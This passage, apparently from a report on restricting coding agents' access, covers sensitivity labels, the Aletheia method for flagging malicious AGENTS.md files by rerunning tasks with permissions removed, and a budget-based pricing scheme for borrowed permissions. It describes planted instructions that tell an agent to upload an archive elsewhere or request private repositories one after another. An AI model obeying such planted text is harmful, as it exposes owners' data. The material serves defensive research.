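A limit based on word search could let the agent read the customer list but block the harmless `report.py`. It would block `.env` for this bug, but perhaps not for one about a failed database connection. A sensitive file can also be useful, as in the deployment run described above, where the command history contained the password the agent was looking for.

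Sensitivity therefore needs its own labels. An owner could mark certain folders and file names, and a scanner could look for text that resembles a password or access key. These labels will miss some cases, such as a password typed into the middle of `zones.py`. Parkinson and colleagues use one score for how much an action can change and a separate label for sensitive data. They list accurate labelling as an open research problem, because a wrong label can defeat the protection.

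### Testing whether access was necessary

Researchers can test whether an agent needs something by removing it and rerunning the task. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with permissions to detect malicious instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to work in a repository.

The paper's tool first has a language model list the permissions that an instruction file asks for. In the paper's example, the task is to rename a function, but the instructions also tell the agent to upload an archive to another computer. That requires permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the other computer. The tool runs the task once with all three permissions and once with each of them removed, starting from the same files each time. If the full run and a restricted run both pass the tests, the missing permission was unnecessary and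 the tool flags the instructions as suspicious. It also checks that removing a permission actually blocked the access, since permission to read a whole folder would still let the agent read the archive.

Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and three of 85 harmless ones. Each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of $0.22. All these tests used the same small renaming task in Python, so the results may not apply to harder tasks.

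The same method could test a read footprint. The calendar agent opened ten files, so one full run and ten runs that each hide a different file would show which files it could do without individually. Shi, Chen and colleagues point out two limits that would also apply here. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing item was necessary, because agents also fail for other reasons. And an agent may be able to do without either one of two items, but not without both. For example, the calendar agent might be able to learn how the library represents offsets from either `units.py` or `format.py`, but need one of them.

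The answer also depends on the tests. If they don't check documentation, the method will wrongly label `docs/timezones.md` unnecessary. Since the method needs tests for a correct fix, it is more useful for studying old bugs than for limiting what an agent reads when fixing a new one. An owner could use the results to choose a better starting set of files.

### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for access instead of only allowing or refusing it. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a maximum set by the owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills, and the agent can see the price before it chooses what to do:

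```
cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over the borrowed permissions)
```

The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* depends on how many of three things the session has: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 when the session has one of these and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses a request that would add the third.

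In the paper's example, an agent must fix a failing build after reading public issues, which count as untrusted text. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access to a public repository raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, or about 14 because this is the agent's second request. If the agent reads for six minutes, then writes for six and gives up both permissions, it uses 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

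The paper also simulates an attack in which planted text makes the agent request one private repository after another. The rate at which the agent uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute over eight requests. The remaining budget can't cover the ninth, so the system alerts the owner. The system also refuses the agent's attempts to publish anything, regardless of how much budget remains.

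These are worked examples with invented settings, and nobody has tested whether models respond sensibly to such prices. The proposal charges for whole repositories, so a reading limit would need prices for folders or files. Pricing could suit a limit that widens in stages, because a few extra source files would cost little, while a sudden run of 50 requests would bring in a person. Pricing wouldn't protect a single password, because an agent can read one in seconds at almost no cost. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either banning access whose misuse can't be undone or requiring human approval each time.
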